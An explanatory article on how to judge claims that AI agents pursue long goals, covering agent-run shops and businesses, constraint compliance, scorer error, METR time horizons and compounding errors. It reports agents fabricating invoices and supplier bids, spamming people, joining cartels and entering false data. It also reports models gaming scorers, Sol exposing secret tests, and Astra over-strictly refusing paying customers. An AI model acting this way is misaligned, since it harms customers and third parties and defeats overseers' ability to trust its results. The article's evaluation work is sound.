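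The customers in an office full of AI researchers at least cooperated. Anthropic also gave Claudius to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*. There it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

Andon Labs has since opened a real shop with the same stake as in Suleyman's test. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. A Ukrainian article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000 and adds that Andon Labs legally employs the staff and settles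 personnel matters itself. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to a local reporter's account of a shop that was still losing money fast. The founders say they want to learn where agents fall short, not to build a retail chain, so a loss is still useful to them, but Suleyman's test requires a tenfold gain.

### The plan and the money

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried a smaller version of the million-dollar goal. He writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month.

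The model screened 22 ideas and settled on Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning, before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, wrote a marketing plan, and proposed prices. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed this in at the end of a semester. But when the model proposed sending requests to local governments, he told it to build a demonstration instead. He worried that the model would take customers' money and give them little in return.

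So the business earned nothing, and the episode is evidence only about planning. The model estimated its own chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick suspects that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week, but that would be a different goal, because three hours a week comes to 156 hours a year and he had offered four hours.

The same model soon had a chance to earn real money in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting, and all fifteen lost money.

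| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, and an agent that left the money in the bank would have beaten all three. These losses don't include the cost of running the models.

Mollick's target of $20,000 a year works out at about $176 every 77 hours. Fable's businesses took in an average of $140 each, fairly close to that, but spent about $340 each. Three days is too short to judge a business, since most new firms spend before they earn. Chance also affects the results, because a business that averages one sale every 77 hours would make none in about 37% of such periods. The results are strong evidence that these agents couldn't turn a quick profit, but much weaker evidence about how they would do over a year.

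Sales figures can also mislead. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in total sales from seven real vending machines, but this is not profit, and the company charged the agents a fee when its staff helped with ordering and restocking.

An earlier experiment with real money went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from online threads and spammed them. If a few people had paid Qwen's invoices, a score based only on the bank balance would have counted the fraud as a success.

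Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the experiment, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. Saying that they "ran a business autonomously for 72 hours" would be true but a poor description of what they did. Their computing cost about $2,800, more than their combined capital of $2,100.

### How constraints change a score

A rule against fraud would have turned Qwen's invoices into a failure however many people paid. Adding rules like this can lower a score sharply, even when the agent usually follows each of them. Suppose a goal comes with ten constraints and an agent meets each one in 95% of runs. If the failures are independent, it meets all ten in

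0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60% of runs. To meet all ten in 90% of runs, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

If an agent meets each of ten constraints in 95% of runs, it could meet all ten in anywhere from 50% to 95% of runs, depending on how much the failures overlap. The rate is 95% if the same runs break every constraint, and 50% if no run breaks more than one. An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent did the whole job therefore has to count the runs that met every constraint.

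In software tests, partial success can far exceed full success. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites NL2Repo-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents build 104 complete code repositories and automatic tests check the requirements. The best average share of tests passed was 40.2%, yet agents fully completed no more than five repositories, or under 5%. The number of completed repositories is the relevant measure for a claim that an agent reaches long goals, though the share of tests passed is more informative about progress when full success is rare.

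Nobody can write down every constraint in advance. Under Vending-Bench 2's instructions, only the final bank balance counts. Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while reaching a balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Most employers would fire someone for that, but it didn't violate the scoring rule.

A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 had behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did, and showed none of the deceptive behaviour the company had found in three other Claude models. Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was less capable in some respects, rather than because it was more honest, since it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists under robots rather than retail.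 A bank balance reflects both business skill and willingness to cheat, and we can't separate the two unless the evaluator reports the violations next to the balance.

Agents can also apply a constraint too strictly. The businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench had to deliver within 24 hours, and Faisal reports that Astra read this so literally that it turned away paying customers. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter a false one. These differences can't be seen from profit alone, and a user might reasonably prefer any of the three agents depending on the job.

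The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive, and each defines AGI as one unified system that meets four conditions. For "weakly general" AI, the system has to pass a Turing test, use common sense to resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. For the stronger question, it has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer questions in many academic fields, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

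Requiring one system to meet all four conditions rules out many narrow systems, since a program built to play one video game won't pass the SAT. But the date then depends on whichever condition is met last. If a system could do a year's work for a software company but couldn't assemble a model car, the stronger question would stay open. The forecast may therefore change because of news about robotics. Assembling the car is also the only condition on either list that looks much like a long practical project, so meeting the others would be weak evidence of an ability to pursue long goals.

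### Checking whether the goal was reached

Automatic tests take little effort and apply the same standard to every run. The better ones inspect the end state. AppWorld, which Peng and colleagues describe, has 750 tasks across nine apps. It checks the apps' final state, so it can also catch an agent that completed the task but changed something it shouldn't have.

How often a test is wrong depends a lot on where it came from. Peng and colleagues cite an audit by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which an AI judge re-examined runs that automatic tests had already graded. The judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from tests written by hand for the benchmark, and with 32.4% of the verdicts from tests taken from pull requests, the changes that programmers submit to a shared project. A plausible reason is that programmers write pull-request tests for one particular solution, so a different solution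 that works just as well may fail them. The judge can be wrong too, so 32.4% isn't the tests' error rate.

Scorer errors do the most damage when real success is rare, as it often is with long goals. Suppose a scorer wrongly passes 10% of failed runs and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones (invented figures again). If an agent reaches its goal in 30% of runs, the scorer passes 34% of them, and about a fifth of those passes are false. If the agent succeeds in only 2% of runs, the scorer passes 11.6%, and 84% of those passes are false. A first reported success on a very difficult task therefore deserves a closer look than the fiftieth success on an easy one.

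The error rate can also depend on the agent, because some models try to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. The startup Gray Swan measured how often this happened in 25 scenarios, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates may be quite different on other tasks, but with a spread this wide, an evaluator who checks a scorer on one model can't assume it is equally reliable for another. A ranking based on automatic scores may partly reflect how much each model exploited the scorer.

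People can notice failures that no one thought to test for. Mollick also asked Fable to find an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research, preregister its hypothesis and methods (commit to them publicly before analysing the data) and write the paper. The model produced a paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company, and Mollick found it better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the model never preregistered the study. It kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. It would still have passed a test that only checked for a file containing a research plan.

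Human review is slow, and the paper is 182 pages long. Another AI model, acting as peer reviewer, twice found problems that needed fixing. No person, including Mollick, has fully checked the results, so it would be wrong to count this run as a success or a failure yet.

A reasonable compromise is to have automatic tests grade every run and have people check a random sample of the passes and failures without knowing which model produced them. The sample gives an estimate of how often the tests pass runs that failed or fail runs that succeeded. If someone offers a single run as proof of general intelligence, sampling isn't possible, so a person has to check the whole run.

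### What a run report must record

Peng and colleagues recommend that evaluators declare the task, the conditions for passing, the tools and the scorer before the run begins, and afterwards report the costs, the retries and any tasks they excluded. Their advice is for coding benchmarks, but most of it applies equally well to a shop. Together with the cases above, it suggests that a report should include:

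1. **The goal.** The exact instructions and constraints that the agent received, and what would count as success, all fixed in advance.
2. **The system.** The model's version, the harness, the tools and accounts, and the starting money.
3. **The attempts.** How many runs there were, including those that failed or that someone stopped early.
4. **The result.** Evidence from outside the agent's own account, such as a bank statement with refunds and disputed payments, next to what a simple rule would have earned and what doing nothing would have earned.
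5. **The violations.** How many runs met every constraint, and what the agent did in the others, including anything that broke no stated rule but that a reasonable client would object to.
6. **The costs.** Computing, fees and advertising, with the time the agent spent working listed separately from the time that passed.
7. **The scorer.** Who or what decided that the run succeeded, and how often that scorer was wrong in a sample that people checked.
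8. **The human interventions.** Who stepped in, when, what they did, and whether the agent had asked for it.

The last item, human help, needs the most detail. Astra filed 21 requests for human help in Make Me a Million-Bench, even though the rules allowed none, and even a refused request shows where the agent got stuck. The kind of help also matters. Someone who stacks Claudius's shelves does physical work that a language model can't do, while the employee who knew about the onion law supplied knowledge and judgment needed to run the shop. If a report lists both as "human support", a reader can't tell whether the agent lacked a body or the competence that the test was meant to measure.

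## Measuring length and allowing for accumulated errors

Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it takes people. An agent's working time is a poor measure of what it achieved, even when someone has checked the result, because an agent can spend twelve hours on a job that a person would finish in twenty minutes, or the reverse.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

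1. **Collect tasks of very different lengths.** The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The current suite has 228 tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 157 come from a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five are research-engineering projects, and 66 are software actions that take less than a minute.
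2. **Time people doing them.** METR recruits professionals, who in the original study had about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would.
3. **Run the AI system on each task,** about eight times in the original study, and record how often it succeeds.
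4. **Fit a curve** that relates success to the logarithm of task length.

The curve is a logistic one:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives 50%.

If a system has a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.7, a two-hour task is one doubling longer than its horizon, so it completes the task 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.7) ≈ 33% of the time. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and 1.386 ÷ 0.7 = 1.98, so that length is 1.98 halvings shorter than an hour, or 60 ÷ 2^1.98 ≈ 15 minutes.

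In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon as 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that, across models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a "one-hour time horizon" at the 50% level will fail about half of the one-hour tasks it is given.

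The 80% figure isn't really a separate measurement. One of the paper's main authors explains in a note on METR's website that the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a system improves on very long tasks, the curve may flatten, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at any task. The author adds that the suite can't measure a 99% horizon, which would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

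### The latest figures

Horizons have grown quickly, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the best systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months. METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's note says its author has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

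METR's public chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The next month, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different results from the same runs.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range where METR trusts the suite |

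METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed the secret tests, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run on the same harness.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable. Counting cheating as failure correctly measures whether the agent reached its goal under the stated constraints, but it probably understates what Sol could have done, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without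 cheating. Anyone who quotes 270 hours as evidence of general intelligence should know that METR's usual method gives a figure 24 times smaller.

### What an hour of human time means

According to METR's note, a time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace at a given success rate, not how long the AI can work unattended. The AI usually works much faster than a person.

The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. METR gave some repair jobs from its own code to outside contractors and to the code's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The easiest job for the maintainers was adding simple comments to ten files, which took them less than five minutes. A contractor took about an hour and a half, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts. On these jobs, the contractors' times predicted the models' performance better than the maintainers' times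 did, probably because the models were also new to the code.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, so experts estimated their lengths. According to METR's note, these include most of the longer tasks. A systematic error in the experts' estimates would therefore distort the figures for the newest models most.

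Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether equal proportional increases in horizon mean equal progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve. On tasks not used to fit it, their version predicted results better than a refined version of METR's formula on all twelve scoring measures. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements.

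The best models passed the flat region some time ago. The shape of the curve beyond 30 hours is what matters for them now, but the longest tasks are 30 hours long and nobody has measured the curve past that point. It could be flat again there, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement, or steep, in which case they would stall.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay, argues that time does not measure difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. The essay also objects that METR's tasks all have precise goals that a program can check. Companies can train models on such tasks, so the models are probably better at them than at problems where nobody knows in advance what a solution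 would look like.

The time a task takes humans can be a useful measure even if it doesn't capture everything that makes the task hard. It predicts AI success quite well on METR's software tasks, but much less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found only a weak relationship for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. According to METR's note, time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. A time horizon is therefore evidence about one kind of work, and using it as evidence of breadth requires a separate argument.

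The essay's second objection is harder to answer, and METR largely concedes it in its note. To write automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", which includes novelty, limited resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. Since a program could score all the tasks, even the messier ones were tidy compared with ordinary work.

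### Whether AGI would have an infinite horizon

If AGI can do everything a skilled professional can do, at least as well, then no task that people can handle is too long for it, so its time horizon must be infinite. Kwa and colleagues accept that a future AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon", and METR calls the argument good in its note. This conception of AGI is Ngo's t-AGI with the time limit removed.

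Another version of the argument relies less on definitions. Working for a day requires several skills that working for a minute doesn't, such as keeping notes and noticing that a plan has failed, but working for ten years probably requires few skills that working for one year doesn't. A system that acquires these skills one after another would eventually run out of new ones to learn, and its horizon would then jump from about a year to any length.

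METR's definition of the horizon creates a problem for both versions. METR finds the task length at which a system's own success rate falls to 50%, without comparing it to people's success rate, which also falls as tasks get longer. Ord reads from a graph by Kwa and colleagues that the people METR timed succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. By METR's definition, then, skilled professionals have a time horizon of roughly 90 minutes on METR's tasks, which is shorter than o3's, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

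This figure is unfair to people, who often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, according to METR's note. But a fairer figure would still be finite. METR counts only successful attempts when it sets a task's length, so it would record the Northwest Passage as a three-year task, even though several earlier expeditions had failed and one in the 1840s lost every man. A system that succeeded at half of all such three-year tasks would do far better than people, yet its horizon would be three years.

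We could rescue the argument by redefining the horizon as the task length up to which a system does at least as well as people. An infinite horizon would then follow from the definition of AGI, but we couldn't confirm it by testing, because a finite set of tests can only show that the system does at least as well as people at the lengths tested.

Some people also use the argument to forecast. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if AGI is coming and has an infinite horizon, growth has to become faster than exponential. This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that AGI is coming, so it isn't evidence that AGI is coming soon. METR's note points out how much such forecasts depend on the details. In one forecasting model, changing a single number for how quickly growth speeds up can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

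An infinite horizon on one kind of task would not show general intelligence either. A program of a few lines can alphabetize a hundred million names, which would take a person years by hand, and with enough memory it could sort ten times as many.

### Four kinds of length

The sorting program succeeds because its task is long in only one sense. Peng and colleagues distinguish several senses of length, and compare renaming a hundred things in a program with migrating an application to a new database design. Suppose either job would take a programmer four hours.

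| Measure of length | A hundred independent renames | A database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Number of stages | 100 | 4: the design, the storage code, the interface, the app |
| Depth of dependency | 1, because no rename relies on another | 4, because each stage builds on the one before |
| Length of transcript | One command, or hundreds of messages | Probably long, because each stage needs testing |

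METR's method would treat the two jobs as equally long. But planning matters much more in the migration, because a poor design choice may not cause trouble until the app fails three stages later. Depth of dependency is the most relevant of the four for showing that an agent can plan.

The length of the transcript, the record of everything the agent read and wrote, is the least relevant measure of a task's length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, point out that an agent may take 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at the same step. They instead measure a task's length by the fewest useful actions that would complete it. By this measure, finding and buying wireless headphones for less than $200 has a length of eight, however many actions an agent takes.

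Wang and colleagues then lengthen tasks by making them deeper or broader. They deepen a task by inserting necessary steps between the existing ones, such as extra permission checks, and broaden it by combining independent tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and report that failures of planning and memory became dominant as tasks grew. An AI judge labelled the failures after the runs. Its labels agreed well with a human expert's on 40 runs, but agreement on what a failure looks like doesn't establish what caused it.

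They also found that step counts don't compare well across settings. An agent controlling a robot arm may reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely at a three-step sequence, while a web agent can easily handle a similar number of steps. A claim that an agent completed a 200-step task therefore means little unless we know what the steps were.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks would be difficult even if nothing about length itself caused trouble. Suppose a task has n stages, the agent passes each one with probability p, and any failure ruins the run. If the outcomes are independent, the probabilities multiply, just as they did for an agent with ten constraints to meet:

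P(passing all n stages) = pⁿ

To find the number of stages at which success falls to one half, set pⁿ = ½ and solve for n:

n = ln(½) ÷ ln(p)

At 90% per stage, this is about 7 stages. At 99% it is 69, and at 99.9% it is 693.

The last two figures differ by a factor of ten, though an agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% would perform almost the same on any single stage. A system's horizon can therefore grow enormously only by doing the same kinds of things more reliably, which makes a longer horizon weaker evidence of more general intelligence.

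How an agent becomes reliable matters. It can pass 99.9% of stages by making mistakes at only 0.1% of them, or by making mistakes at 1% and noticing and repairing nine in ten. Noticing that a plan has gone wrong and changing it is much closer to what people mean by intelligence than avoiding small errors such as mistyped commands.

There is some evidence that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two older models, GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks it failed were harder.

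Ord applies the same reasoning to minutes instead of stages. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this is a constant hazard rate, and it also describes radioactive decay. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. With a half-life of one day, it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

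The model also predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% one. Setting 0.5^(t/h) = 0.8 gives t/h = ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32, so a 60-minute horizon at 50% becomes 19 minutes at 80%. METR's curve with a slope of 0.7 gives 15 minutes, which is close. The two curves diverge for longer tasks.

| Task length in human time | Success on METR's curve (60-minute horizon, slope 0.7) | Success with a constant hazard (60-minute half-life) |
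|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

If this agent completes an eight-hour task, it is mildly lucky on METR's curve, but under a constant hazard such a success should happen only about once in 256 attempts. A single success on a long task may therefore be a sign of unusual ability or a fairly ordinary event, depending on which curve is right.

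Ord judged that both curves fitted the data on six models about equally well. He preferred the constant hazard because it is simpler, but called for a formal comparison. A constant hazard implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. Real success rates therefore seem to fall more gradually with task length than a single constant hazard allows.

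Ord anticipated one reason why the average success rate can fall more slowly at longer task lengths. Some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and the success rate on these stays high enough to hold up the average.

Repeated runs indicate that something besides length affects which tasks an agent passes. If the curve that Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline fully determined the chance of success, and every run were an independent draw from it, all of an agent's runs on a given task would agree in about 60% of cases. They agreed in 83%. An agent with a one-hour horizon reliably passes some one-hour tasks and reliably fails others, rather than having an even chance on each. An evaluator should find out what the passed tasks have in common, because they might resemble the training data.

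People's success also falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. If they succeed half the time at 1.5 hours, they should succeed about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but Ord notes that they were still above 20%. People may be better than these agents at repairing earlier mistakes. Or the group may have included people of very different ability, whose combined curve would fall slowly even if each person had a constant hazard. The AI systems in this comparison are old, so the same gap may not exist today.

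### Comparing a full run with its stages

Peng and colleagues propose testing directly whether accumulated errors explain a result. An evaluator divides a task into stages, and the same agent attempts each one separately from a prepared starting point, where the earlier stages are already complete and correct. Multiplying the success rates gives the expected success of a full run. The horizon residual compares this with how often the agent really succeeds from start to finish:

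Γ = ln(P_expected ÷ P_observed)

Suppose a programming agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts fresh. Its expected success rate for all four is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, about a quarter of the expected rate, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

This takes more runs than most long evaluations include. Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty. With 20 trials of each repair and 20 full runs, the 95% interval around 1.41 is about 0.02 to 2.8, so two successes in 20 full runs are barely enough to show anything besides ordinary accumulation of errors. With 100 full runs, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 2.1. The true interval is probably wider if the separate and full runs share tasks or starting states.

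| Residual | Example, with 41% expected | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10% observed, Γ = 1.41 | Full runs go worse than the stages predict | Why: lost track of the goal, damaged its own work, or couldn't plan without help |
| About zero | 41% observed, Γ = 0 | Stage success and accumulated errors are enough to explain the result | That the stages were easy, or that the agent can't plan |
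| Negative | 60% observed, Γ = −0.38 | Full runs go better than the stages predict | That the agent recovered from mistakes, rather than having more attempts or more information |

An agent that completes a long task with a residual near zero has done about as well as its results on the separate stages predict. The full run therefore adds little evidence of general intelligence beyond those results, and the task may still have been a series of easy steps. If the stages were new and difficult, the stage results may be impressive, and they are easier to repeat than the full run.

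A negative residual is more favourable to the claim, because a capable agent might learn about a project early and use that knowledge later, or notice a fault and go back to fix it. Evaluators still have to rule out more ordinary causes, such as a full run that allows more retries than the separate stages did.

A positive residual can be misleading in the other direction. To test stages separately, the evaluator has to specify each one, which reveals the plan to the agent. An agent that can't divide up a task on its own might then pass every stage but fail the whole task. In that case, the residual reflects an inability to plan rather than anything that went wrong as the run grew longer.

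The stages also have to fit together. An agent may solve the first stage in a valid way that doesn't match the prepared starting point for the second. Peng and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for several reasonable ways of dividing the task and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them. When the expected success is near zero, the residual is too unstable to be very useful.

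They found no published study that does all this, but several have done parts of it. ChainSWE (2026) contains 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains, in which each repair builds on earlier ones. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own earlier changes. In one setting, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same agents could fix when they started from correct code, so nearly half of those failures seem to come from the agents' own earlier errors. The rest were on bugs that they couldn't fix even from correct code.

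SWE-Milestone (2026) has 98 milestones in seven software projects. Agents scored roughly 80% or more when they attempted each milestone from a correct starting point, but the best score was 38.03% when they worked through a project continuously. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Accumulated errors might explain some of that fall. If the project were a single chain of 14 milestones, the average number per project, an agent with a 93.2% chance at each would reach the end 37% of the time. The score of 21.1% is lower, which suggests a further problem. This is a rough guess, because scikit-learn may have more milestones than average and a score isn't the same as a rate of complete success. Peng and colleagues note that measuring how much of the fall accumulated errors leave unexplained would require following the actual dependencies between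 milestones.

Neither study shows why earlier work makes later work harder. Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested one possible cause with a simple task in which a model tracks a changing quantity. They held the number of turns and the format of the history constant, and changed only how many earlier answers were wrong. Models did better at the same turn when the history contained fewer errors. A mistake therefore makes another more likely even in a transcript of the same length, so the assumption that stages are independent is too optimistic. The task is artificial, so the size of the effect in real projects is unknown.

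In SWE-Marathon (2026), the harness sometimes replaced a long transcript with a summary. None of the 71 runs in which it did so succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Many of those runs may already have been failing, because an agent in difficulty probably writes a longer transcript. Testing whether summaries also cause failures, by removing something the agent needs, would require summarising some runs and not others at random.

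### A million correct moves

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take at least 1,048,575. Language models failed at much smaller versions, which set off a dispute about whether they can reason.

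In 2025, MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI laboratory, solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, making more than a million moves without an error. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of getting every move right would be about 1 in 10^4577.

MAKER treats every move as a separate task and decides each one by vote. A fresh call to a language model receives only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, so the model doesn't have to keep track of a long transcript. Several calls answer the same question, and MAKER accepts an answer only when it leads every other answer by a fixed number of votes. It also discards answers that are suspiciously long or badly formatted.

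Voting works because it reduces errors much faster than it increases the cost. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and there is one wrong alternative. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the wrong one wins is

(1 − p)ᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99% accurate and a move needs a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. With a lead of four votes, the chance of completing it rises to 99%.

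This is an achievement in making unreliable parts work reliably together, but it is very weak evidence of general intelligence. The people who built MAKER supplied both the rule and the division into moves, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle perfectly. The task is also very long by other measures, but that doesn't make the evidence stronger. Each move depends on the one before, so the depth of dependency is also more than a million. At one move per second, a person would need 291 hours, about 26 times GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by METR's usual method.

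The puzzle is easy because the current position contains all the information the next call needs, and because each move has one right answer that independent votes can converge on. If most calls made the same mistake, voting would only make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Replacing a firm's booking system has neither advantage, and much of the work is deciding how to divide the job into parts.

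## Testing in unfamiliar environments

An agent that replaces a firm's booking system may have devised its own plan, or it may have followed a procedure that appeared thousands of times in its training data. Keeping this particular job out of the training data wouldn't tell us which. The relevant measure is *training coverage*, which is how densely a model's training data samples the kind of task being tested. If coverage is high enough, an agent can succeed at a task it has never seen without adapting to anything.

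### Familiarity without seeing the test

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on his puzzles, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how a developer could build up such coverage. Each puzzle in the first two versions of its benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The official test puzzles are secret, but a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, almost any secret puzzle will be close to one the model has practised.

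Chollet calls this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

ARC Prize believes this has happened to its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. The paper's evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor the colours, but the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

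The model's naming two colours correctly is strong evidence that it had seen ARC puzzles in training. A model that hadn't would have little reason to mention colours, and if it guessed two of the ten at random, it would get both right about once in 90 tries. It is much weaker evidence that anyone trained the model on invented puzzles. The public puzzles and programs for displaying them have been on the web for years, so the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary training on web pages. The line is about equally likely under either explanation, so we can't use it to decide between them.

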